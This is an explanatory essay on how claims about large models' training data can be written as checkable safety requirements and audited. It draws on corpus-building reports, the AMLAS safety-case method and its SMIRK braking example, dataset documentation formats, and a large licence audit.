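# Training data specifications as auditable safety requirements for large models

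## What a claim about training data says, and what an audit must check

A large language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its developer trains it on a huge collection of documents, the corpus, using a procedure that adjusts billions of numerical settings, the weights, to improve the predictions. The model's knowledge and much of its behavior come from the corpus. Developers, legislators and safety researchers therefore make claims about the corpus, for example that it covers a given language, contains no instructions for making weapons, came from lawful sources, or did not include the questions of a well-known test.

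A training data specification is a written set of requirements that a model's training data must meet. It can serve as a safety requirement only if an auditor can check it. The auditor can be anyone other than the developer, such as a regulator, a court's expert, a contracted assessor or an outside researcher. How much the auditor can check depends a good deal on how developers assemble a corpus.

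### How developers assemble a corpus

Developers get most of the text from the web, either with their own crawlers (programs that visit and copy pages) or from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Commercial developers disclose little about how they then process it. Anthropic, for example, describes the data behind its Claude Fable 5 model as a "proprietary mix" and names deduplication and classification among its cleaning methods, but gives no further detail. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for its open Olmo 3 models, and the steps are broadly typical.

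*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes filtering 104 Common Crawl releases, which held 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules first removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, and pages not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, followed by near-copies, such as the same article under two different page headers. A last pass cut repeated passages out of individual documents. This left 9.7 billion web documents, about 4% of the starting number.

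Next comes mixing, where the developer decides how much of each kind of text the model will see. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, trained many very small models on different mixtures, and used the models' test scores to choose the proportions. The team allowed the best pages to appear up to seven times and left out some of the poorest. The full pool, which also included scientific PDFs, program code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, held 9.3 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The final mix held 5.9 trillion, three quarters of them from web pages.

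Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, used this mix. A much shorter stage of 100 billion tokens followed. The team labeled about 57 billion of those tokens synthetic, meaning that other AI models had written or rewritten the text. Fine-tuning came last and used example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems the model was rewarded for solving. Fine-tuning data is tiny beside the pretraining corpus, but it shapes how the finished model responds to people, so a claim about "the training data" that covers only pretraining leaves out important material.

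Synthetic data adds a further difficulty because its origins include the training data of the model that generated it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists three of the company's earlier models as sources of synthetic data, along with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models. In their survey *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn that biases and proprietary material can pass from one model to the next through synthetic data, and that its use makes sources more uncertain.

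Olmo 3's training corpus is relatively small. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion tokens for a mid-sized model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its larger new model on 33 trillion. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked the box for "more than 10 trillion tokens" of text, the highest of the three ranges on the form. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 50,000 years to read 10 trillion tokens. Nobody, including the developers, has read any of these corpora in full, so every statement about what they contain rests on software, samples or trust in a supplier.

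### Four kinds of claim

A coverage claim is a claim that the data includes enough of some kind of material. OpenAI describes the data for GPT-6 Astra as multilingual, with "substantial representation across EU official languages". No finding could contradict this, because "substantial" has no number attached. A checkable version might require at least 20 billion tokens in each of the 24 official languages, and name the tokenizer used to count them and the classifier used to identify each document's language.

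The requirement should name the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because the token count depends on it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the model's corpus is 12.5 trillion tokens with its own tokenizer, and estimates that the same text would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers compared. Developers can give exact figures. In *Think Twice*, a report on two models built by a single researcher, Vollmer (2026) gives the pretraining corpus as 806 files with 804,755,808,835 tokens and publishes a hash for it, a short fingerprint computed from the data that in practice changes if the data changes at all.

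An exclusion claim holds that the developer kept some kind of material out of the training data. For GPT-5, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". This wording does not specify what the filter looked for, how strict it was or how much it missed. A cutoff date is also an exclusion claim. The GPT-6 Astra summary has "some data collected no later than 6 August 2026", which would be true of any corpus containing even one document collected by that date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish from before 1918, a limit so definite that one modern preface in a reprinted novel would break it.

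Auditors benefit from separating claims about a filter from claims about the resulting corpus. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training data included code files only if they had permissive licences and were no larger than one megabyte. An auditor with the files can check the size limit conclusively with a few lines of code. "The corpus contains no private personal data" is much harder to verify. For its PDFs, the Olmo team sensibly asked whether a document of each type is meant for the public. A conference paper with its authors' names and employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same details had to go. However, a language model made the first judgement from only the opening page of each document, so it could miss private details further in. The step removed 4.9% of the documents then in the pool, but this figure does not show how many it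 should have removed. The filter's recall, the share of unwanted items that it catches, is missing. A checkable exclusion claim would name the classifier and the threshold, state that no document in the corpus scores above that threshold, and give the recall on a labelled test set that the auditor can inspect.

A provenance claim concerns where data came from, who made it and on what terms the developer obtained it. In the public summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which rules out almost nothing. The Olmo team makes more specific claims about its PDFs, stating that the crawler identified itself by name, obeyed robots.txt (the file in which a website lists what crawlers may copy) and did not bypass paywalls. To check these claims, an auditor would need each document's address and crawl date, and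 an archived copy of the site's robots.txt from that day.

Such records are easily lost. In *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found the problem worst in "datasets-of-datasets", which bundle hundreds of other collections and drop their original documentation. Even careful projects use data that has passed through several earlier collections. Olmo 3's LaTeX papers came from Proof-Pile-2, which had taken them from RedPajama, so any claim about their provenance can be only as reliable as the records of those two projects.

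A contamination claim concerns whether material used to test a model was also in its training data. If it was, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. The claim "We removed evaluation data" is vague. Vollmer is more specific and reports checking every file against the evaluation benchmarks by 13-gram matching, which looks for runs of 13 consecutive units of text that appear in both. An auditor could repeat the search if given the list of benchmarks, the rules for handling case and punctuation, and the amount of overlap that counts as a match. Those details would make the claim exact, but the search would still miss reworded test questions.

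### What an audit has to establish

Precise wording makes an audit possible, but the audit must still establish that the claim is true of the corpus the developer presents, that the developer trained the released weights on that corpus, and that meeting the claim affects the model's behaviour.

The most familiar part of an audit is checking whether the claim is true of the corpus. Past experience suggests that auditors should not rely on the builder's description for this. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that when groups publish their corpora, outside researchers who examine them "keep finding what the builders did not report". In response, the builders of that paper's Polish corpus audited its content before training began.

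The link from corpus to weights is easier to overlook. Once training is over, the weights contain no pointer back to the documents, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, so a developer could show an auditor a clean corpus that had little to do with the model. The published corpus can also differ from the training data without bad faith. Ettinger and colleagues state in a footnote that the training mixes they released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. The Open-1B corpus holds 450 billion tokens but the run stopped at 400 billion, so about a ninth of the published data never reached the model. Vollmer's configuration file named one optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, but the training code never read that line and used a different one throughout pretraining. The training curves showed no sign of the error. Although this error did not involve data, a configuration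 line that names a safety filter is equally weak evidence that the filter ran.

Publishing everything so that others can repeat the training is not enough to verify a claim about the data either. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and different chips use different orders. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an honest repetition therefore produces slightly different weights, and an auditor cannot tell whether rounding or undisclosed data caused the mismatch. They avoid this problem in their own model by fixing the order of every operation, so that anyone can replay a single training step and compare the result bit for bit. Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary software. Another approach to the same problem is to use commitments, which fix data in advance through a published fingerprint without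 revealing it.

An audit must also check whether the training data affects the model's behaviour, because a verified claim about the data may otherwise have no bearing on safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better aligned than its predecessor and that the improvements extend to "the composition of our pre-training data". That may well be true, but the card describes the training data in a single sentence and gives no comparison that would isolate the data's effect from the other changes between the two models.

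Such comparisons are feasible at small scale. To judge a new data source, the Olmo team continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from the source plus 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared the results with those from continued training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They measured skill in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Supporting a safety claim requires the same design with a measure of harmful behaviour, and some reason to think that the result carries over to a much larger model. Even a perfect audit of the data does not provide this evidence. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit shows which biases the data may have introduced into a model, but does not remove them.

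### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor can do depends on the access level, that is, on what the developer lets the auditor examine.

| Access level | What the auditor has | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | Summaries, system cards, technical reports | Judge whether a claim is precise, and compare it with the developer's other statements |
| Model outputs | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Test behaviour, and look for passages that the model has memorised |
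| Model weights | The model itself, on the auditor's machines | Measure how predictable the model finds a given text, and retrain it in experiments |
| Corpus and training records | Documents, filtering code, logs, intermediate versions of the model | Count, search and sample the data, and test its link to the weights if the records allow |

For the best-known commercial models, the public has the first two levels. The documents may contain very little information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on "diverse datasets" from the internet, partners, users and trainers, and scores the statement zero as an account of how the company acquires data. Outputs and weights support membership inference, a test that uses a model's behaviour to judge whether given data was in its training set. This test can suggest that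 a particular text was present, but it is a poor way to show that a whole category was absent.

Open-weight models such as those of DeepSeek and Qwen come with their weights but not their training corpus. Olmo, Apertus and Pythia come with both. A developer can also let one auditor inspect the corpus in confidence, so a closed model can still be audited.

### What a random sample can prove

Suppose an auditor has the whole corpus of one billion documents and wants to check that it contains none of a forbidden kind. The auditor cannot read them all, so they examine a random sample and find no forbidden documents.

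Let *p* be the true share of forbidden documents. The chance that one random document is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which a clean sample would have had a chance below 5%. The limit lies where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, gives *np* ≈ 3, or

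*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 30,000 clean documents, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 100,000 forbidden ones, and Olmo 3's mix of 3.87 billion documents could contain nearly 400,000. The same bound applies whatever the size of the corpus, so the number of violations that may remain grows in proportion to corpus size.

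Some risks depend on the number of forbidden documents, since a few data points can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, as Donaghy and colleagues note. To rule out more than 250 forbidden documents in a billion, the auditor must bring *p* down to 0.00000025, which requires reading 12 million documents and finding none forbidden. At one minute each, this takes 200,000 hours, or about a hundred people working for a year. A sample misses a given document with a probability equal to the share of the corpus left unread, so ruling out even a single forbidden document with 95% confidence requires reading 95% of the corpus, or 950 million documents.

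These figures also assume the favourable case, in which the auditor, not the developer, draws the sample and the reader recognises every violation. If the reader recognises only half of them, the bound doubles, to 200,000 documents in the first example. When some pages appear seven times in the mix, a count of distinct documents also understates how often the model was trained on them.

Software can scan every document, which can settle the question for known items such as a listed file or an exact phrase. When identifying an item takes judgement, the scan relies on a classifier that may miss some cases, so the auditor has to estimate its recall, usually from another sample. Random sampling works well for a claim such as "fewer than one document in a thousand contains personal data", which a random sample of 3,000 documents with no personal data would support. If a specification demands total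 absence, a single sampled document can show that it was violated, but a sample can hardly ever confirm that it was met.

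## Data requirements for a pedestrian detector

Engineers who build machine learning into vehicles already write training data specifications as part of their safety work. They start with a way the vehicle could hurt someone and work back to what the training data must contain. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers this whole process. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of it in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

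The method produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that the plant meets it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can become mere paperwork, and that critics find little robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation.

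### From a hazard to a data requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the hazard is that the car fails to notice someone. Engineers first turn this hazard into a safety requirement for one component, the object detector, which must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position when the car is 50 metres away. They then restate the requirement in measurable terms. The detector might have to notice people with at least 93% accuracy, whatever their pose, and draw a box around each person that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.

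Only then do the engineers write data requirements, which fall under four criteria.

- **Relevance** is the match between the data and the place where the system will run. The camera in the training images must sit roughly where it will sit on the car, which rules out aerial views.
- **Completeness** is the spread of the data over the conditions that the system will meet. The images might have to come from all times of day and include sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and streets lit by lamps.
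- **Accuracy** mostly concerns labels. A pedestrian is not a single point, so the requirement might tell labellers to record the edge of the person closest to the roadway.
- **Balance** concerns proportions. The guidance illustrates it with a medical case, a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from male patients.

The team next collects three separate datasets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and test it on the second. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them. The people who assemble it look for realistic cases in which the model may fail. The team records its decisions in a log.

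Validation means checking the datasets against the requirements and justifying any shortfall in writing. For example, a small child running in front of a fast car is an obvious safety concern, but nobody can practicably film many such events. A team can check completeness by counting which combinations of conditions the images cover. Hawkins and colleagues take a detector for 43 types of road sign and divide its conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a program can list those with no images, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Datasets for most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but the team knows which ones are missing and has to explain why the gaps are tolerable.

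The data part of the safety case then claims that the data requirements are sufficient for a safe model to be possible, and that the data meet them. It does not claim that the model is safe. Hawkins and colleagues write that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will satisfy its safety requirements, so the method also requires testing the model, and then the whole system that contains it.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

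*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a model classifies it as a pedestrian or not from the camera image. The paper identifies two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking hard for something that is not one.

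SMIRK's operating environment is deliberately limited. The system is designed for a single-lane rural road through green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The specification has 20 data requirements, most of them adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. The team removed the word "sufficient" from the completeness requirements because it was not specific enough. They then wrote scripts to generate the data. The simulator's catalogue had eight human figures, and each appeared in 616 scenarios that varied its speed, direction and distance from the car, for 4,928 scenarios in total. In another 100 scenarios, spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossed the road. The table shows how the team checked some of the requirements.

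| Criterion | Requirement | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images show a road that matches the operating environment | Review of the scripts, and inspection of a sample of images | Team judged it met |
| Completeness | Pedestrians appear at all distances from 10 to 100 metres | Plot of the distances in the data | Full range present |
| Completeness | Pedestrians range from standing still to running at 15 km/h | Plot of box shapes, as a sign of arm and leg movement | Team judged it met |
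| Balance | Enough examples for fairness by gender and age | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures | 50% men, 37.5% women, 12.5% children |
| Accuracy | Boxes contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large | Boxes computed from the simulator's own record of each pixel, and inspection of a sample | Team judged it met |

These checks vary in strength. The distance plot is conclusive, but the plot of box shapes is only indirect evidence about speed. The scripts would have shown speed directly. They list speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so none of the listed scenarios includes the stationary pedestrian that the requirement demands.

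A larger problem with the balance statistics is that they describe all three datasets together. The team put each human figure in only one dataset, because images of the same figure on the same empty road look much alike and sharing them would have made the tests too easy. The development data had two men and one woman, and the only child went into the verification data. The model therefore trained on no children, which an auditor could not have known from the fact that children make up 12.5% of the whole dataset. Under AMLAS, each dataset should meet the requirements.

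### Whether the data requirements predicted behaviour

Although its training data contained no children, SMIRK detected 99.4% of the children in the verification images within the 80 metres that the safety requirements cover. It detected only 78% of pedestrians who were partly out of view at the edge of the image. The specification required "examples with different levels of occlusion" but set no minimum number, and such images make up about 0.5% of the verification data. These are only two results from one simulator, but they show why, under AMLAS, checking the data cannot replace testing the model.

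SMIRK passed on most of the main measures. It detected pedestrians within 80 metres in 94.4% of verification images, against a requirement of 93%. The detector alone raised false alarms in 0.21% of images, above the limit of 0.1%. Adding a second model that rejects objects unlike the training data reduced this to 0.015%. The second model also rejected some real pedestrians, so the share missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the limit of 7%.

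The system failed one written requirement that Borg and colleagues count as satisfied. The requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images. The test used a limit of 3%, and the complete system's rate was 2.3%. Anyone can find the discrepancy because the requirement, the test and the result are all public.

In the final simulated drives, SMIRK began braking in all 25 basic pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for a cone or a cube. The team warns against using the system in a real vehicle.

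SMIRK also has unusually good evidence of which data produced its weights. The team published the code and the 185 gigabytes of data, and trained the detector from scratch, so an outsider can regenerate the images and repeat the training. AMLAS itself relies on the developer's log for this evidence, and a log would not stop a developer from misleading an auditor. AMLAS also allows developers to start from an existing model. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the developers start with a network trained for an autonomous truck. They record their reasons for reusing it, but their five data requirements do not cover the data used to train that network, which also shaped the weights.

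### Where the numbers come from

The SMIRK team took their 93% threshold from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then tested whether it suited their system. A safety engineer would prefer to derive such a figure from a tolerable accident rate. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) attempts this for a car that uses a model to find lane markings and keep itself centred in a highway lane.

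The requirements start with the whole system, where the chance that the car leaves its safe area must be below one in 100 million per hour. From this limit follows one for the perception software, whose estimate of the car's sideways position may not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 images in a row. To meet that second limit, the model must classify at least 88.9% of images correctly, find more than 91% of the real markings, and be right more than 99.5% of the time when it reports a marking.

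The derivation involves a good deal of judgement. Assuming that errors tend to persist from one image to the next, the team calculated that the model could fail on at most 2.7% of images. They then chose the 88.9% threshold, which permits failure on 11.1%, based on validation results and the protection offered by other parts of the vehicle. This choice may be reasonable, but the threshold can't be calculated from the accident rate alone.

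The chain of safety requirements also stops at the model and does not extend to the training data. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume a properly collected dataset and leave its requirements to future work, while Paterson and colleagues list justifying the four data criteria on safety grounds as an open question. Neither study shows how many images of children, or of rain, a given accident rate would require. Data requirements in this field are precise and checkable, but linking them to risk still depends on expert judgement.

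### What a general-purpose model lacks

SMIRK's specification was possible because the system had a bounded operating environment, a single task and a dataset built for that task. General-purpose language models meet these conditions poorly, and Paterson and colleagues state in a footnote that such models are outside the main concern of AMLAS.

The most serious difficulty is defining the operating environment, because coverage can only be measured as a share of all the conditions the system may meet. SMIRK's team could take much of the list of conditions from the simulator's catalogue. For real roads, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose starting with a small part of the environment, such as sunny weather, and adding others, such as rain, until the parts together cover everything that affects the model. The process can end because conditions that don't affect the model can be left out, as air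 temperature can if it makes no difference to lane detection.

For a public chatbot, the list would have to describe whatever people might type, in any language and for any purpose. If experts agreed on just 20 features of a conversation, with five levels each, there would be 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations, nearly three for every token in DeepSeek's 33-trillion-token corpus. The bigger problem is that there is no agreed list, so an auditor cannot say what is missing. An auditor could still check a requirement for 20 billion tokens of each official EU language, but meeting it would not show that the data cover the situations in which the model could do harm.

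Errors are harder to define for a general-purpose model because it has no single task. SMIRK's detections count as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap on at least half of the area they cover together. But whether a chatbot's answer about drug doses is safe depends on who is asking and why. Habli and colleagues observe that developers rarely specify the intended context of general-purpose models, contrary to the long-established practice of treating safety as a property of a system in its context.

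The difference in datasets is less absolute. SMIRK's team made each image to fit a requirement, whereas a pretraining corpus starts as text collected by web crawlers. Fine-tuning data is much closer to SMIRK's data. Developers commission or generate much of it for a known purpose, and it is small enough for people to inspect a meaningful share. An AMLAS-style specification would be easiest to apply to fine-tuning data.

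### Specifying one hazard or one use

A general-purpose model could still have a data specification for a narrow hazard. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities are a concern in any context, such as the ability to help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. For a hazard like this, engineers can follow the AMLAS path without listing every use of the model. The model might be required to give novices no more help with a fixed set of dangerous tasks than an ordinary web search does. The data requirement might be a claim that text on the hazard has been excluded, with a named classifier, threshold and recall. Defining the boundary of one subject is much less work than describing all conversations, and developers have already tried filtering biological-threat text from pretraining data.

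The BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues could include such a specification, though they do not propose one. Their template places the argument about an AI model inside wider arguments about the system around it and the ethics of using it. For a model with one purpose, the argument follows AMLAS, including its data requirements. For a general-purpose model, the developer argues for each dangerous capability either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence comes particularly from tests of behaviour, independent audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The four data criteria do not appear in this part of the argument.

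Behavioural tests give more direct evidence that a model lacks an ability than a description of its corpus does, but testers may fail to bring out an ability that a determined user later finds. Habli and colleagues cite the difficulty of eliciting capabilities as an unsolved problem for safety cases of this kind. Verified exclusion of the relevant data would give a separate reason to believe that the ability is absent, provided that the filter missed little and the model could not piece the knowledge together from what remained.

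The other way to narrow the problem is to restrict how the model is used. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model only to summarise discharge letters can define an operating environment by listing its departments, types of letter and languages. It can then write data requirements for the letters used in fine-tuning and testing, and check them much as SMIRK's team did. The specification would not cover the pretraining corpus, so the hospital would have to rely on the developer's claims about it.

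## Datasheets, data cards and the audit of 1,800 datasets

A hospital that has to rely on a developer's claims about its pretraining corpus will usually find them in a document the developer chose to publish. The best-known formats are datasheets, data cards and model cards. Researchers designed them mainly to help people choose data and models sensibly, and all three depend on the honesty and diligence of whoever fills them in.

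### What the documents ask

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. Its questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators answer them. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that a question about consent, for example, can still change how they collect it. They also advise against automating the answers, because they want creators to reflect on what they are doing.

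Some of the datasheet questions would be useful to an auditor, such as how the creators verified that a sample is representative, whether they kept the raw data, and whether their cleaning software is available. With the raw data and the software, an outsider could run the cleaning again and compare the results. But creators who kept nothing can say so and still have a complete datasheet. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend datasheets as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition".

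An early version of the datasheet questions had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Trials with product teams at two large technology companies showed that teams were likely to avoid such questions when they were grouped together, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones, such as how the dataset's creators asked people for consent. This probably helps auditors too, since a consent form is easier to check than a general statement that the dataset is lawful.

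Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed data cards, a more structured format, with 12 teams at Google (*Data Cards*, 2022). The template covers 31 themes, from funding to known biases, with questions about each at up to three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, the team first states whether the dataset contains any, then whether it collected each one on purpose, and finally its reasons and the possible effects on later use. Many answers at the middle level are statistics, which an auditor with the data could recompute. The reasons are harder to check because they leave little trace in the data.

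Pushkarna and colleagues also report problems with how teams filled in the cards. Teams often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, which carried over its errors. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers could not tell whether the answer was unknown or the question did not apply. To improve quality, reviewers rated the cards from "Poor" to "Outstanding" on five dimensions, including accountability and usefulness. These ratings mainly measure whether a card helps readers reach acceptable conclusions, so a clear card with wrong numbers could score well.

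Review sometimes exposed problems. One card, for a set of 30,000 images in which annotators had labelled people's apparent age, listed nearly 40% of the age labels as "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable and asked what criteria the annotators had used. Pushkarna and colleagues say third parties should be able to evaluate such documents, but they designed the cards for people deciding whether and how to use a dataset, who have less reason than an auditor to suspect the answers.

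A model card is the publisher's description of a trained model, including its intended uses, test results, risks and, usually, its training data. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) observes that model cards are often vaguer about training data than about other matters, and that readers must take them at face value because nothing prevents a publisher from lying. The single sentence on training data in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra fits this description.

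Voluntary documents may also come late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

### Tracing 1,858 datasets by hand

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and legal experts, examined what happens to documentation once datasets circulate. It audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 text datasets for fine-tuning. The audit appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024), *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*. The preprint, by Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), *The Data Provenance Initiative*, describes the method in detail.

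For each dataset, the annotators gathered all the licence information from the paper, the collection, GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. A label on Hugging Face counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. If they found no licence for the data, they recorded the licence as "unspecified". Finally, they sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution, and require adapted versions to carry the same terms. Where a dataset had several licences, the strictest terms applied.

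Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers to find out where the text came from. Wikipedia was the most common source. About 7% of the datasets drew on web pages that their creators had not identified, so the volunteers could not trace the text's origin even by hand.

Mahari and colleagues report that the hosting sites omitted licences for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%. In the table of counts from the preprint, agreement means that the site and the audit put a dataset in the same category: commercial use allowed, non-commercial only, academic only, or unspecified.

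| Site | No licence listed | Agreement with the audit, all datasets | Agreement where the site listed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 67% (349 of 519) |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 46% (260 of 569) |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 86% (478 of 559) |

Most of the errors on GitHub and Papers with Code were missing licences that the annotators found elsewhere. When Papers with Code listed a licence, it was usually in the right category, but more than half of the licences listed on Hugging Face were in the wrong category. Hugging Face showed 462 datasets as open to commercial use, but the audit found that 122 of them had non-commercial or academic-only terms, and it found no licence for the data in another 164. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data.

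A developer who relied on these labels could make a false provenance claim in good faith. Tracing can also reveal conflicts between a model's terms and the terms of its training data. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model whose makers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to build competing models, but it is disputed whether they bind people who did not generate the output themselves.

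The audit reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%. However, it established only which licences the dataset creators had stated, and they may have had no right to license the text. Mahari and colleagues note that these creators often just download and compile text that other people wrote. An auditor checking whether the original writers agreed to this use would have to trace the text at least one step further back.

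This kind of work is also hard to extend to pretraining. The annotators examined 1,858 datasets, most of which had a paper or project page to consult, whereas a pretraining corpus can hold billions of documents. Longpre and colleagues surveyed tools for recording consent and provenance and found partial solutions but no complete system. Some tools attach information about origin to an image or document, and others let creators register whether developers may train on their work. Standards for describing datasets and libraries that collect the descriptions address other parts of the problem.

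### How many public claims outsiders can check

Two studies presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 measured how well developers support their public claims. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field reproducibility rubric to judge whether an outsider could validate each claim using only the information released with it. Only 13 of the 61 claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context in which the developer ran the test.

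The study is small and does not focus on training data, but claims about data face the same obstacles. The share that can be verified could well be lower for data, since anyone with access to a model can try to repeat a test of its behaviour, but few outsiders can see a corpus.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that tests language models. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported. The two studies used different scales, so the gap between 21% and 38% does not show that one set of developers was more careful.

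*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twelve indicators concern how the company acquired its data, such as its five largest licensed sources and the name of its web crawler. Three concern data processing. Five concern the properties of the data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would let an outsider replicate it.

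The companies scored 31% on average for data acquisition and 15% for data properties, the lowest of any area. Eight of the 13, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on data properties. Only IBM named its licensed sources. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for acquisition but none for properties, so a company can describe in detail how it gets its data without disclosing how much it has or what is in it. Outside the data group, no company earned the point for measuring and disclosing the overlap between its training data and its capability tests.

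IBM earned all 20 points for data, which suggests that the other companies could disclose much more. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage them from doing so. The scores describe each company's flagship model as of May 2025, before OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra. The average total score fell from 58 to 41 in a year, but the two figures are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new and several others had become stricter.

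A company can score highly on the index without an auditor confirming anything it disclosed. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from published material. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89% of cases, so the scores are a fairly reliable measure of what companies disclosed, but not of whether it was true. A company can also earn a point without giving the information if it explains that a contract with another party forbids disclosure.

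### Machine-readable and signed metadata

Some of the errors in the licence audit arose because people copied information between websites by hand. Machine-readable formats can reduce such errors. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts a dataset's name, licence, files and structure into standard fields. A developer could use them to find every non-commercial dataset in a collection of thousands, or to check that a downloaded file matches its listed hash. But if someone enters the wrong licence, every program that reads the field will repeat the mistake. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that standards for documenting datasets help with communication but do not make the contents verifiable.

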